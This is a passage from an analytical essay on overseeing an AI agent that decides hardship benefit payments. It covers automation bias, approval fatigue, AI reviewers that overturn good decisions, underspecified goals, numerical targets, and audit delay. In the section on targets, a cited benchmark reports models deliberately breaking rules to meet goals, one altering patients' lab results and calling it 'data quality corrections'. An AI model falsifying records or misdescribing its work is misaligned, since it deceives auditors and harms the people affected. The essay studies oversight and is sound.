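Green concludes that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. An agency can get around a ban on fully automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Officials with real discretion often use it badly. London police using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct about three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode recommendations to release people, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations don't solve the problem either, because in some experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more.

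Automation bias is people's tendency to defer to an automated system and check less for themselves. It can lead to errors of omission, as when a caseworker never asks about an eviction because the hardship-payment agent didn't flag one. She makes an error of commission if she signs the agent's refusal for "income not proven" even though there is a shelter's letter in the file. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Agencies also adopt algorithms because they outperform staff at some part of the job, then ask the same staff to spot the algorithms' mistakes, which can be harder than deciding the case from scratch.

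Green's second criticism is that a human check makes a faulty system look safe and shifts the blame onto junior staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Public registers can also make a system look safer than it is. One algorithm register says that caseworkers have the final say over Avola, a decision-support tool. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this claim "a comforting but shaky reassurance".

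Green writes about people who judge individual outputs as the algorithm produces them, so his evidence applies most directly to the caseworker who approves 200 files a day, and less to an auditor who examines a sample months later. But an auditor who reads the agent's answer before forming her own view may defer to it in the same way.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Newer experiments suggest that people trust bad advice too much and good advice too little. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 difficult questions about California's food benefit rules. Caseworkers without help got 49% right. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question, and the researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53% to 100%.

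Caseworkers who saw almost perfect suggestions scored 27 percentage points higher than those without help. But on easy questions, which unaided caseworkers usually got right, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. On hard questions, caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions scored just 65%, so they must have rejected good advice about a third of the time. About 37% of participants failed an attention check, but Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because real caseworkers also have many demands on their attention.

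Experts may do better than Green's survey implies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks from their own field. Most of the nine used online workers with little stake in the outcome, and the evidence of automation bias was much weaker where experts did realistic work. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports that judges frequently override algorithms and cites a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm.

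Training may help people judge when to trust a system. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy were less likely than members of the public to change their answers after seeing advice. They also responded more to good reasons for confidence, such as error rates and the extent of testing. The experiment cannot show that their training caused the difference. Together, these studies make Green's conclusion look too sweeping for experienced staff with time to think, but a caseworker who has to hurry through her files lacks that time.

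### Reviewing under load

Reviewers with a backlog have a reason to check less. In the mathematical model from *Queue & AI* (2026), time spent on one file becomes harder to justify as the queue grows, so a file has to look riskier before the reviewer will examine it. The model describes what an efficient reviewer would do, and experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites one study in which people relied more on automation when rushed and another in which they relied on it less.

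Evidence from people who supervise AI agents is more worrying. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond what the agent should have done, or about 40%. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the figure is tentative.

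*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled computer files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests. In 31 cases, the approval request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. A caseworker who sees only "refuse, income not proven" has the same difficulty, because that line doesn't mention the shelter's letter.

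A high approval rate is poor evidence that a system works well. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. But fewer individual checks need not mean less oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often.

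Reviewers can also become less vigilant over time. In Spatola's (2026) experiments, reported in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, people came to rely more on assistants that gave direct answers, and they missed even obvious mistakes when those assistants later made them. He recommends testing whether officials can still detect failures after long use. The benefits agency could add ten files with planted errors to each caseworker's monthly workload, and treat her signature as a weak safeguard if she catches only four.

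Agencies can also help caseworkers check decisions well. Caseworkers could write down a provisional decision before seeing the agent's. Green says this has improved results in experiments, although it uses up some of the time the agent saves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training people on cases where the system is known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding it doesn't hurt their careers when managers measure output.

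Any reviewer, human or machine, also needs an accurate estimate of the error rate. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), 40 reviews began with the claim that drafts were wrong 3% of the time, when the true rate was 30%. In 29 of them, the reviewer looked nothing up. When given the true rate, the reviewer looked something up in all 40 reviews.

### Approval before deployment

Green would move the main safeguard from the official who reviews the algorithm's output to the agency's decision to adopt the algorithm. The agency would first have to justify the system in writing, showing that the system does not violate fundamental rights, that it suits the type of decision, and that any human oversight works in tests. Researchers would usually run those tests first with ordinary people in a lab, then with the officials who would use the system. The agency would keep monitoring after launch.

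The public or a democratically accountable body would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the system without approval. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

Green's approach would probably rule out the hardship-payment agent as designed. He argues that the more discretion a decision needs, the less suitable it is for an algorithm, and that people should make high-discretion decisions mainly or entirely themselves. One objection is that people also decide badly. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 44% of refusals of American food benefits are incorrect. Green points out that governments can reform a bad process without adopting an algorithm, but an agency with 10,000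 applications waiting may not have a better process ready.

Green also bases his view on the premise that algorithms follow predetermined rules, which fits the risk scores of 2022 better than today's agents. But an agent that can read an unexpected letter may judge it badly, so the agency would still need the evidence Green asks for.

That evidence can be hard to interpret. Magesh and colleagues worked with Colorado's labour department on an AI system that drafts follow-up questions for unemployment claims. Staff rated it highly, and the questions were substantially better than those in historical records. Many agencies would consider that enough to adopt it. But in a randomised trial on real past cases, staff with the system worked no better or faster than colleagues without it, although it may have made their work more consistent. Both groups did better in the test environment than the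 historical records suggested, so an agency without a control group would have credited the AI with the whole improvement. The trial supports Green's call for testing, but also shows that approval can depend on which comparison the agency chooses.

### AI systems as reviewers

If each file took two hours, people would need about 133 full-time staff to re-examine all 10,000 of the hardship-payment agent's monthly decisions. Agencies with large caseloads may therefore want AI to do some of the reviewing. Magesh and colleagues report that the US Social Security Administration already uses AI to help flag possible errors in disability decisions. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, has recommended that agencies consider such tools for quality assurance.

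AI reviewers often reject good work. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five language models correct and faulty programs and asked whether each program met a written description. On one set of programs, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct ones when it had to answer only yes or no. That rose to about 59% when it also had to explain its answer, and to 73% when it had to propose a fix as well. It accepted no faulty programs under the longer instructions, but it had accepted only about 2% of them when answering yes or no.

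The effect varied between the five models, all of which are older than today's best. In about 14% of the mistaken rejections that Jin and Chen classified, the model cited a requirement that was not in the description. An AI reviewer of hardship decisions could similarly object to a payment because the file had no bank statement, even though none was required.

A reviewer that catches more errors isn't necessarily more useful. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had a model answer 100 competition mathematics problems, and it got 52 right. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each answer, and the first model could revise the rejected ones once. When the model reviewed its own answers, it rejected 85% of the wrong ones but also 35% of the right ones. A reviewer from a different model family rejected only 56% of the wrong answers but just one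 of the 52 right ones. The final score rose to 64 with this second reviewer and to 58 with self-review, though the gain from self-review could have been due to chance.

Self-review did little damage in this pilot because the reviews did not bind the first model. In 15 of the 18 cases where the reviewer rejected a correct answer, the model kept its answer. In the other three, it switched to a wrong one.

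False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 hardship decisions are bad, and an AI reviewer has the same error rates as one of Tanveer's reviewers had on mathematics problems. Those rates won't carry over exactly, but they illustrate the arithmetic.

| AI reviewer | Bad decisions flagged | Good decisions flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 85% of bad decisions and rejects 35% of good ones | 85 | 3,465 | 2% |
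| Catches 56% of bad decisions and rejects 2% of good ones | 56 | 198 | 22% |

If a caseworker spends 20 minutes on each flag, the reviewer that catches more errors creates work for about eight full-time staff, while the other creates little more than half of one full-time person's work. If reviewers could replace decisions without a caseworker's involvement, the one that catches more errors could turn up to 3,465 good decisions a month into bad ones.

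### An experiment on the power to overrule

*Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) tested how much damage AI reviewers do when they can replace decisions freely, and how much requiring proof of a breach reduces that damage. The tests used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, on 96 policy tasks and 96 budget tasks, each with seven options.

In the policy tasks, seven invented parties each preferred a different policy. The chosen policy had to be close enough to one protected party's preference, and the best permitted policy was the one closest to all the parties overall. In the budget tasks, the options were packages of public projects. A package had to stay within a budget and cover enough of a protected group, and the best permitted package was the one with the greatest public benefit.

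Ali gave the reviewer three versions of the first decision in every task: one correct, one that broke a binding limit, and one that was permitted but not the best. He then applied two rules to each review. Under free replacement, the reviewer's recommendation became final if a computer could read it. Under proof of breach, it became final only if the reviewer recorded figures showing that the first decision broke a limit and the replacement did not, and a program confirmed that the figures were accurate. Because both rules were applied to the same reviews, any difference in the results came from the reviewer's power to overrule.

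On the policy tasks, each model spoiled 85 of the 96 correct decisions when it could replace any decision. Requiring proof of a breach prevented all of this damage, and the models still repaired just as many rule-breaking decisions. The requirement also blocked a few improvements, since free replacement had turned two of Qwen's permitted decisions and six of Mistral's into the best option.

The budget tasks involved a much harder trade-off. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of decisions that ended up as the best option when the reviewer had to prove a breach.

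| First decision | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +59.4 | +40.6 |
| Rule-breaking | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Permitted but not best | −51.0 | −87.5 |

As Ali notes, the rules determine the direction of the effects in the top and bottom rows. A reviewer that must prove a breach can neither spoil a correct decision nor improve a permitted one. The experiment measured how large these effects are.

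### How the first decisions affect the choice of rule

The overall effect of requiring proof is the sum, over the three states of the first decision, of each state's share of decisions multiplied by its effect:

net effect = share correct × effect on correct + share rule-breaking × effect on rule-breaking + share permitted but not best × effect on permitted but not best

Ali gave each state an equal share. For Qwen on the budget tasks, this gives:

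(59.4 − 2.1 − 51.0) / 3 = +2.1 percentage points

The uncertainty around this figure runs from −4.2 to +8.3, so requiring proof may have made no overall difference. For Mistral, the result is:

(40.6 + 0 − 87.5) / 3 = −15.6 percentage points

Mistral was often able to find a better package, so it did more good when it could replace decisions freely.

These results depend on the equal shares Ali chose for the experiment, and the case for restricting the reviewer is stronger when the first decision-maker is better. If 80% of first decisions were correct, 5% broke a limit and 15% were permitted but not the best, requiring proof would give a net gain of about 39.8 points with Qwen and 19.4 with Mistral. If no first decisions broke a limit, more than about 46% would have to be correct for the requirement to help overall with Qwen as reviewer, or 68% with Mistral.

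The reviewer's skill matters too. When Ali had the models make the first decisions on the policy tasks, Qwen got only 8 of 96 right, and most of the rest were permitted but not the best. Free replacement corrected two of its decisions and spoiled seven, even though there was plenty of room for improvement. Requiring proof corrected one and spoiled none.

Counting only the best decisions also treats a missed improvement and a breach as equally bad. In the controlled tests, requiring proof increased the share of decisions within the binding limits, for both models and both kinds of task. On the budget tasks, the share rose by 28.5 percentage points for Qwen and 4.2 for Mistral. A government that considers breaches much worse than missed improvements might therefore require proof even where it reduces the number of best decisions.

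Ali also told the reviewers explicitly that they could keep a decision, replace it or refer it elsewhere. In 48 tasks, Qwen kept every correct decision but also kept 19 of the 48 that broke a limit. Mistral replaced all 48 correct decisions with worse ones. Neither model referred any decisions, so giving them the option to keep or refer a decision did not reliably make them cautious.

The experiment comes from a single-author preprint. Its tasks were synthetic, with a known right answer among seven options, and its two models were far smaller than today's leading systems. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a better AI reviewer, or a human one, would spoil a good decision. The formula applies more widely, but anyone using it needs figures for their own reviewers and decisions.

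### What this means for human review bodies

A human reviewer can do things that Ali's models could not, such as phone a shelter to confirm a letter, so she may spoil fewer good decisions and find more improvements. The rule for overruling may also change how she reviews. If she can overrule only by proving a breach, she might gather better evidence, or she might stop looking at cases where she expects to find only poor judgement. Ali's comparison of the two rules could not measure this effect, because he applied both to the same review.

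The proof requirement suits limits that a reviewer can check from records. For example, a reviewer could safely be allowed to stop a hardship payment that exceeds the maximum or goes to someone who lives abroad. Software may help where eligibility rules are detailed. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a system for checking California's food benefit decisions against the written rules.

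The agent's refusal to help the woman in the shelter breaks none of its three hard limits, so a strict proof requirement would leave the decision in place. The reviewer could argue that the refusal breached the instruction to act "fairly", but competent reviewers may disagree about what fairness requires. A reviewer who can overrule decisions on that basis has almost as much freedom as Ali's unrestricted reviewers. Ali also warns that a proof requirement can reliably protect the wrong objective if the list of binding limits is incomplete.

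Ali suggests, but did not test, giving reviewers a narrow power to correct proven breaches and leaving other improvements to a different process, such as a vote or a human decision. For hardship payments, the reviewer could stop a payment that breaks a hard limit but return the woman's case to the agency for reconsideration, with the shelter's letter and her reasons. If the reviewer is wrong about a case it returns, the agency has a chance to notice before the mistake affects anyone.

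## Reviewing decisions when the goal is only partly specified

To find that a decision is wrong, an auditor has to compare it with a criterion. For the hardship-payment agent, she has three hard limits and a one-sentence instruction that leaves much open. Suppose the month's last €400 could go to a pensioner with a broken boiler or to a family a week behind on the rent, and the agent pays the pensioner. The instruction doesn't establish whether that choice was right or wrong.

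Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely settle how they should be applied, so somebody must still decide which facts matter and which principle gives way when two conflict. Companies that train chatbots often face this problem when they ask people, or other AI models, to choose the better of two answers and then train on those choices. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compared such choices with a list of principles. In many cases the principles conflicted or favoured neither answer, so the outcome depended on the judgement of whoever was choosing. Even when every relevant principle favoured the same answer, people frequently chose the other one.

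### Breaches, unreasonable choices and contested choices

The hardship-payment agent's decisions can be sorted in a similar way.

| Class of decision | Example | What the reviewer can compare it with | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a hard limit | The agent pays €1,200, or pays someone who lives abroad | The ledger and the population register | The decision is wrong |
| Unreasonable choice | The agent refuses a woman without a bank statement and ignores her shelter's letter | What a competent official could defend after reading the file | The decision is probably wrong, and she can explain why |
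| Contested choice | The agent makes a few large payments instead of many small ones | Nothing in the instruction | Only what the agent chose and whom it affected |

Reviewers tend to agree on whether a rule was broken. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) used four AI models to judge whether other AI agents had deliberately broken ethical, legal or safety rules in simulated workplaces. Each pair of judges agreed on 86.5% to 95.1% of the runs. Explicit rules gave the judges a common standard, though they may have made some of the same mistakes.

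The border between unreasonable and contested choices is less clear. The auditor who sorted 400 refusals found 6 indefensible and 354 defensible, but a stricter colleague might have found 15 indefensible. Another competent official would have paid many of the people whose refusals were defensible. The auditor can describe those people, but if she writes that the agency should have paid them, she is giving her own opinion. Reviewers have several partial substitutes for a complete criterion, and each works for only some decisions.

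### Checking whether the reasons address the right factors

American courts must set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious". Judges who apply "hard look" review check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, not whether they would have made the same decision. Caputo notes that a justification invented afterwards does not count, even if it is plausible. The Supreme Court has also told agencies not to rely on factors that Congress did not intend them to consider, and not to ignore an important aspect of the problem entirely.

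The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* applies these tests to government AI. In one example, an Arkansas algorithm that assessed home care reduced an amputee's hours because the patient had no "foot problems". A reviewer doesn't need to know the ideal number of hours to see that the program overlooked something important. She can criticise the hardship-payment agent in the same way if it ignores a shelter's letter, or if an applicant's neighbourhood changes the result.

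An AI model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones. Courts have the same difficulty with human officials, so they review the agency's procedures instead of trying to determine what the officials were thinking. The Regulatory Review doubts that this is enough for AI, because officials, unlike software, swear an oath of office and have legal protection if they speak up. It also argues that an agency cannot know exactly what an AI system considered. That is true, but a reviewer can still re-run a case with one document removed from the file, such as a letter from a shelter, and see whether the decision changes.

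It is harder to review how much weight the agent gave each factor. The agent could write a refusal that discusses the woman's rent, her missing papers and the letter from her shelter, and still give the missing papers so much weight that nobody in her position ever gets paid. A language model can also easily produce such a discussion, so a reviewer who demands that every letter address five factors will get letters that do, whatever weight the agent gave each factor.

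A reviewer of the hardship-payment agent might respond to a bad case by adding a compulsory factor for it to consider. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) argues that American law has followed a similar pattern for more than a century. Courts and legislators could not follow what expert agencies were doing, so they substituted procedural checks. These accumulated and made agencies slow and rigid without ensuring democratic control. Adding a factor after every bad case could have the same effect on a smaller scale.

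### Asking whether any reasonable official could have decided that way

English courts can review the outcome of a decision as well as its reasoning, by asking whether the decision falls outside the range of reasonable decisions open to the person who made it. The Court of Appeal applied this test to the design of an automated benefit in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020).

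Universal credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, depends on the earnings a claimant receives in each monthly assessment period. Danielle Johnson, who served school dinners, earned £472 a month, and her employer paid her on the last working day. Her assessment period began on the last day of each month. When that day fell on a weekend, her employer paid her before the new period began, so the computer counted two salaries in one period and often none in the next.

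This cost her money overall. Claimants like her could earn a set amount each month, £292 at 2020 rates, before their benefit fell by 63p for every further pound. Over two normal months, her salary would reduce her benefit by about £227. If both salaries fell in one period, she could use the £292 only once, and her benefit would fall by about £411, leaving her £184 worse off.

Perhaps 85,000 claimants had this problem. Another claimant who sued had refused a promotion because of how it would affect her payments, although the government had designed the benefit to encourage work. The department's lowest estimate for changing the software was about £7.35 million. Lady Justice Rose weighed the harm of leaving the problem against the drawbacks of fixing it, and considered whether a fix would fit the scheme. She concluded that no reasonable minister would have refused to fix it, but the court let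 the minister choose how.

A year later the Court of Appeal rejected a similar claim. The claimant worked 16 hours a week at the adult minimum wage, which should have exempted her from the cap on total benefits. But her employer paid her every four weeks, and the exemption depended on her earnings in a calendar month. In 11 months out of 12, the computer counted only 28 days' pay and applied the cap, which cost her perhaps £400 a month. A High Court judge had found this irrational. The appeal judges disagreed, because ministers had deliberately based the exemption on monthly earnings and both houses of Parliament had approved the rules. Lord Justice Underhill wrote that courts cannot judge such schemes "by the standard of perfection".

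The difference between the cases helps a reviewer whose findings are not binding. Both claimants lost money for reasons that look arbitrary. In Johnson's case, a narrow correction would have left the policy intact and served its purpose better. In the later case, a correction meant changing something that ministers had chosen. If the hardship-payment agent requires bank statements and nobody decided that it should, the fault resembles the one in Johnson's case. If a minister chose to require them after considering fraud, a reviewer has less reason to call the result unreasonable.

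She could still compare the requirement with the purpose of the scheme. The judges in Johnson discussed a 2016 ruling on legal aid for victims of domestic violence. The government had refused this aid unless the evidence of violence was less than 24 months old. The court in that case found that the rule frustrated the law's purpose because it excluded so many of the people the law was meant to help. A rule that shut out most applicants from shelters would be open to the same criticism, even if a minister had signed it.

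### Comparing like cases

A reviewer can also look for people in the same position whom the agent treated differently. Another claimant in the Johnson case had a sister who also received universal credit but never had the problem, because her assessment period started on the 15th. A reviewer who sees two such files knows that something has gone wrong without having to decide how much either woman should receive.

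The reviewer can also run the same file through the agent several times. If the amounts range from €300 to €700, the agent is deciding partly by chance. She can also measure how often one principle prevails when two conflict, as Buyl and colleagues do for training data. Suppose that, under the same instructions, the agent chose speed over care in 90% of such cases in January and 50% in June. She cannot say which figure is better, but she can ask the agency why it changed.

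Consistency is a weak test of quality. An agent that refuses every applicant without a bank statement is perfectly consistent, even if that rule is a poor one. A reviewer must also decide which cases are alike, and for that she needs part of the missing criterion. Suppose the agent pays one man €600 on the 3rd of the month and another with the same needs €300 on the 28th, because little of the budget remains. Whether these cases count as alike depends on whether timing should matter, which is contested.

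### Comparing the agent with a panel of officials

A reviewer can ask experienced officials to decide the same files as the agent independently, without first writing down what a good decision is. Disagreement between the agent and an official is easy to misread as error. Suppose two officials, Anna and Ben, each decide the same 100 files, and the only options are to pay or refuse. They agree with each other on 80, and the agent agrees with each of them on 80. A newspaper could report that the agent gets one case in five wrong, but each official would have the same error rate if judged against the other.

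Only one breakdown fits the numbers. The agent agrees with each official on 80 files, which makes 160 agreements in total. On the 20 files where Anna and Ben disagree, the agent must side with one of them, which accounts for 20 agreements. The other 140 come from 70 files on which all three agree, since each of those files counts as two agreements.

| Files | Who disagrees with the other two |
|---|---|
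| 70 | Nobody |
| 10 | Anna |
| 10 | Ben |
| 10 | The agent |

The agent and the two officials are each the odd one out equally often, so the agent's 20% disagreement with each official doesn't show that it is worse than they are. If the agent had agreed with each official on only 60 of the 100 files, it would have opposed both of them on 30, and the reviewer would have reason to worry.

The equal counts don't show that the agent is as good as the officials either. Anna's ten files might be borderline cases of different kinds, while all ten of the agent's are women in shelters, so the reviewer has to read the files where the agent disagrees with everyone else. High agreement can also make everyone look better than they are. Two officials who each paid 60% of applicants at random would still agree on 52% of files. And if the agency has trained all its officials to insist on bank statements,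 a panel of them will endorse an agent that does the same.

A larger panel can help to separate unreasonable choices from contested ones. A refusal by the agent looks unreasonable if five officials would all have paid the person, but five officials can agree by chance even when the choice is contested. If 80% of competent officials would pay her, five drawn at random would all vote to pay about a third of the time, since 0.8^5 is 0.33. The reviewer should therefore ask the five whether they could defend a refusal, as well as what they would do themselves.

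### Setting numerical targets

An agency may try to avoid these difficulties by setting a numerical target. For example, it could tell the hardship-payment agent to decide 95% of applications within two days, and anyone could check whether it did.

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides her effort between several tasks, some of which her employer can measure better than others. If the employer can measure only one of two tasks, and they compete for her time, a bonus for the measured task leads her to spend less time on the other. A larger bonus has a larger effect. For example, a school that pays teachers by test scores may get better scores but less attention to curiosity. If the unmeasured task matters enough, and the worker would do some of it without a reward, the employer does better to pay a fixed wage, even when the measure is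 accurate and she responds strongly to bonuses.

Suppose 1,500 of the month's 10,000 applications arrive with a document missing, and getting the document takes a week. The target allows only 500 late decisions, so the agent must decide at least 1,000 incomplete applications without waiting. If managers also watch for fraud, the agent will refuse most of them. The agency will report that it met its target, and a reviewer who judges the decisions by that target will agree.

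Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is about people who want money, so it applies most directly to the agency's managers. But an AI system can respond badly to a target without wanting anything. Li and colleagues (revised May 2026) gave 12 models 40 simulated tasks in which the honest result fell short of a target. They ran each task once with an order to reach the target and once with a prompt that only stressed its importance. The models deliberately broke ethical, legal or safety rules in 0% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model. Most did so in at least a quarter of runs, and only Claude Opus 4.7 never did. Several models broke rules about as often without a direct order as with one.

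In one task, a model recruiting for a clinical trial had to invite at least 50 eligible patients but found only 30. It changed the laboratory results of the other 25 patients on file and described the changes as "data quality corrections". An auditor who relied on the altered records would have counted 55 eligible patients. Adding a target to a task that calls for judgement can therefore lead a model to break the rules and destroy the evidence. Li and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke such behaviour and deliberately left some checks weak, so the percentages do not predict how often it would happen in a real office.

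Targets are safer when reviewers use them to decide what to investigate than when agents use them as goals. If the average decision now takes one day instead of four, a reviewer can ask what the agent stopped doing. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest separating jobs that are easy to measure from those that are not. The agency could have one system check identity documents under a speed target and another judge need with no speed target.

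### Reviewing the objective as well as the outputs

All the methods above start from decisions the agent has already made. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, thinks this is too late. Troubling outcomes often come from systems that work exactly as their designers intended. He describes an "oversight fallacy", in which governments attach accountability to visible outcomes although someone made the important judgements earlier, when choosing the objective, the data and the measure of success.

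Santoro's example is an invented city that uses one AI platform for traffic, energy, policing and budgets. Over time the platform moves investment towards high-performing neighbourhoods. It sends more police to areas with more recorded incidents, and the extra police record more incidents. Each decision follows from the objectives, so a reviewer who examines them one at a time will find no clear error. Santoro separates administrative errors, such as poor calibration, from political ones, where nobody with the proper authority decided how to weigh equity against efficiency. He wants governments to set limits, before a system starts work, on what it may optimise.

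A reviewer could read 300 decisions by an AI agent that handles hardship payments, find each one defensible, and never notice that together they favour homeowners over tenants. The reviewer could instead start with the decisions made in designing the agent, and examine them like any others. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that when nobody in a bureaucracy is accountable for what an AI system does, decisions about its design are the cause.

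The judges in Johnson read slides from planning workshops in 2011 and 2012, and a minister's email about assessment periods, years after they were written. They found no sign that anyone had told the minister about shifting paydays, but they did find that officials had assured him the computer might be able to flag unexpected changes in income. A reviewer of the hardship-payment agent could ask for the equivalent papers before launch, including records of who wrote the instruction, what alternatives they considered and who approved it. She could then have the agency run last month's applications under several versions of the instruction, including one that puts speed first and one that puts the most severe need first, and publish who gains and loses under each.

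She would still need to look at outputs, because some choices appear nowhere in the design. An agent that receives an unclear application may ask a question, refuse, or pay a smaller sum, and Razeghi points out that such choices show up only when the system is in use. He warns against tests in which a system only rates answers that someone else prepared. He argues that how misleading these tests can be is limited by how far the prepared answers differ from what the system would produce itself. If the two differ in 30% of cases, the error rate in the test can be wrong by up to 30 percentage points. Santoro's proposals include monitoring after launch, so he disagrees with defenders of audit mainly about where to begin.

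### When recommendations become policy

Suppose the auditor notices that the agent treats families and single people alike. She believes children should come first, so she recommends that the agency give families priority. The instruction permits either approach. The agency could decline and publish its reasons, but no manager wants to explain publicly why children don't come first, and changing the instruction takes an afternoon. The agency agrees, and from the following month, 10,000 decisions reflect a preference that no minister or parliament chose.

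The auditor never issued a binding directive, but the result is the same as if she had. A duty to comply or explain makes this more likely, because it puts pressure on the agency whether the finding concerns a breach or a matter of taste. Using an AI agent adds to the risk, because it will probably apply the recommendation to everyone, whereas hundreds of caseworkers would have interpreted it in their own ways and some would have ignored it.

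A later reviewer can also extend a narrow finding to other cases. In Johnson, Lord Justice Underhill wrote that the decision depended on the case's very particular circumstances. The High Court judge in the four-weekly pay case still thought its reasoning applied there even more strongly, but the appeal judges reversed his decision. An agency that thinks an auditor has stretched last year's finding too far usually cannot appeal and can only object in its reply.

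Reviewers can limit the problem by stating which class of decision each finding concerns. They can recommend that the agency stop a breach, or that it reconsider an unreasonable choice, explaining what it overlooked. For a contested choice, they can report the pattern and ask who chose it, without recommending an outcome. Ali's experiment, in which AI reviewers replaced many good decisions with worse ones, is a further reason for restraint. Many national auditors are already barred from questioning policy, but an agent's instructions don't specify which decisions count as policy.

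### Who should complete the goal

If a contested choice keeps recurring, someone should settle it, and the agency can do so by publishing an interpretation of its goal. For example, it could say that hardship is "genuine" if an applicant cannot pay for food, heating or rent in the next 14 days. Applicants can then cite the interpretation in their arguments, and reviewers can check decisions against it. But the agency is then writing the standard for judging its own work and may choose a convenient one. An interpretation can also become a rigid rule that excludes people whose circumstances nobody anticipated. English courts let public bodies adopt policies of this kind but expect them to listen to anyone with something new to say. The agent could follow the same principle by passing a case to a caseworker whenever the interpretation doesn't cover it.

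With precedent, the agency keeps the wording of the goal and builds up decided cases. A senior caseworker or a tribunal decides the case of the woman in the shelter and gives reasons, which the agency has the agent follow in similar cases. This suits questions that depend on detailed facts. But Buyl and colleagues point out that legal precedents develop slowly, which leaves time to correct them, while an AI system can repeat a judgement across millions of interactions at once. The agent must also decide which later cases are similar, and the four-weekly pay case shows that even an experienced judge can get that wrong. The agency should therefore test each new precedent on old files before the agent uses it.

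Neither method gives the agency or a tribunal the authority to decide who gets priority when money runs short. That question should go back to ministers or parliament, preferably with figures. A minister asked what "fairly" means may give another vague answer, but it is harder to be vague when choosing between €1,000 for each of 4,000 people and €400 for each of 10,000.

Politicians may still avoid answering, since vague wording often helped them agree on the goal. When a parliamentary committee took up the four-weekly pay problem in 2019, the department replied that it was looking into it, and it was still considering reforms when it gave evidence in the court case. Meanwhile, the hardship-payment agent has to divide the money. The agency could publish its interim choice, with a date on which that choice lapses unless a minister confirms it.

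## Decisions that outrun review

While ministers, auditors and managers argue about what the hardship-payment agent should do, it keeps deciding about 330 applications a day, so even a correct finding can come too late for thousands of applicants.

### Counting the wrong decisions

If a fault appears and stays until someone fixes it, the number of people it affects is easy to calculate:

wrong decisions before correction = volume × error rate × delay

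Suppose the vendor updates the model on 1 January, and from then on the agent gets 2% of its 10,000 monthly applications wrong. An auditor examines the whole year and publishes her report nine months after it ends. By then the fault is 21 months old and has produced 10,000 × 0.02 × 21 = 4,200 wrong decisions. If the agency takes another nine months to change the agent, there will be 1,800 more.

A caseworker who spends 20 minutes on each file decides about 450 a month. At the same error rate, she would make 189 mistakes in 21 months. Twenty-two caseworkers would together make about as many as the agent, but they would make different mistakes, and a colleague might notice one of them.

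More frequent review shortens the delay, at a price.

| Arrangement | Delay before anyone reports the fault | Wrong decisions by then | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual audit of 300 files | Up to 21 months | 4,200 | 600 hours a year |
| Monthly sample of 300 files | Up to 2 months | 400 | 600 hours a month, or four full-time staff |
| Continuous monitoring | About 16 days | About 110 | Perhaps two engineers, plus time spent on false alarms |

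The monthly reviewers draw their sample at the end of each month and read it during the next. Over 21 months they spend about 12,000 hours more than the annual auditor and prevent up to 3,800 wrong decisions, which is at best a little over three hours for each. That seems a modest amount of work, although in a period without faults they would spend the same hours and prevent nothing.

In continuous monitoring, software counts outcomes as they happen and raises an alarm when a count moves too far from normal. Suppose the agent usually refuses 40% of applications, and the fault turns 200 payments a month into refusals. That adds about seven refusals a day, which is less than the ordinary daily variation of about nine. After 16 days, the excess reaches about three times the variation expected over that period, a common threshold for an alarm. If the agency checks 50 such counts every day, chance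 alone will produce about four false alarms a month, and a cold spell that brings in needier applicants will produce more.

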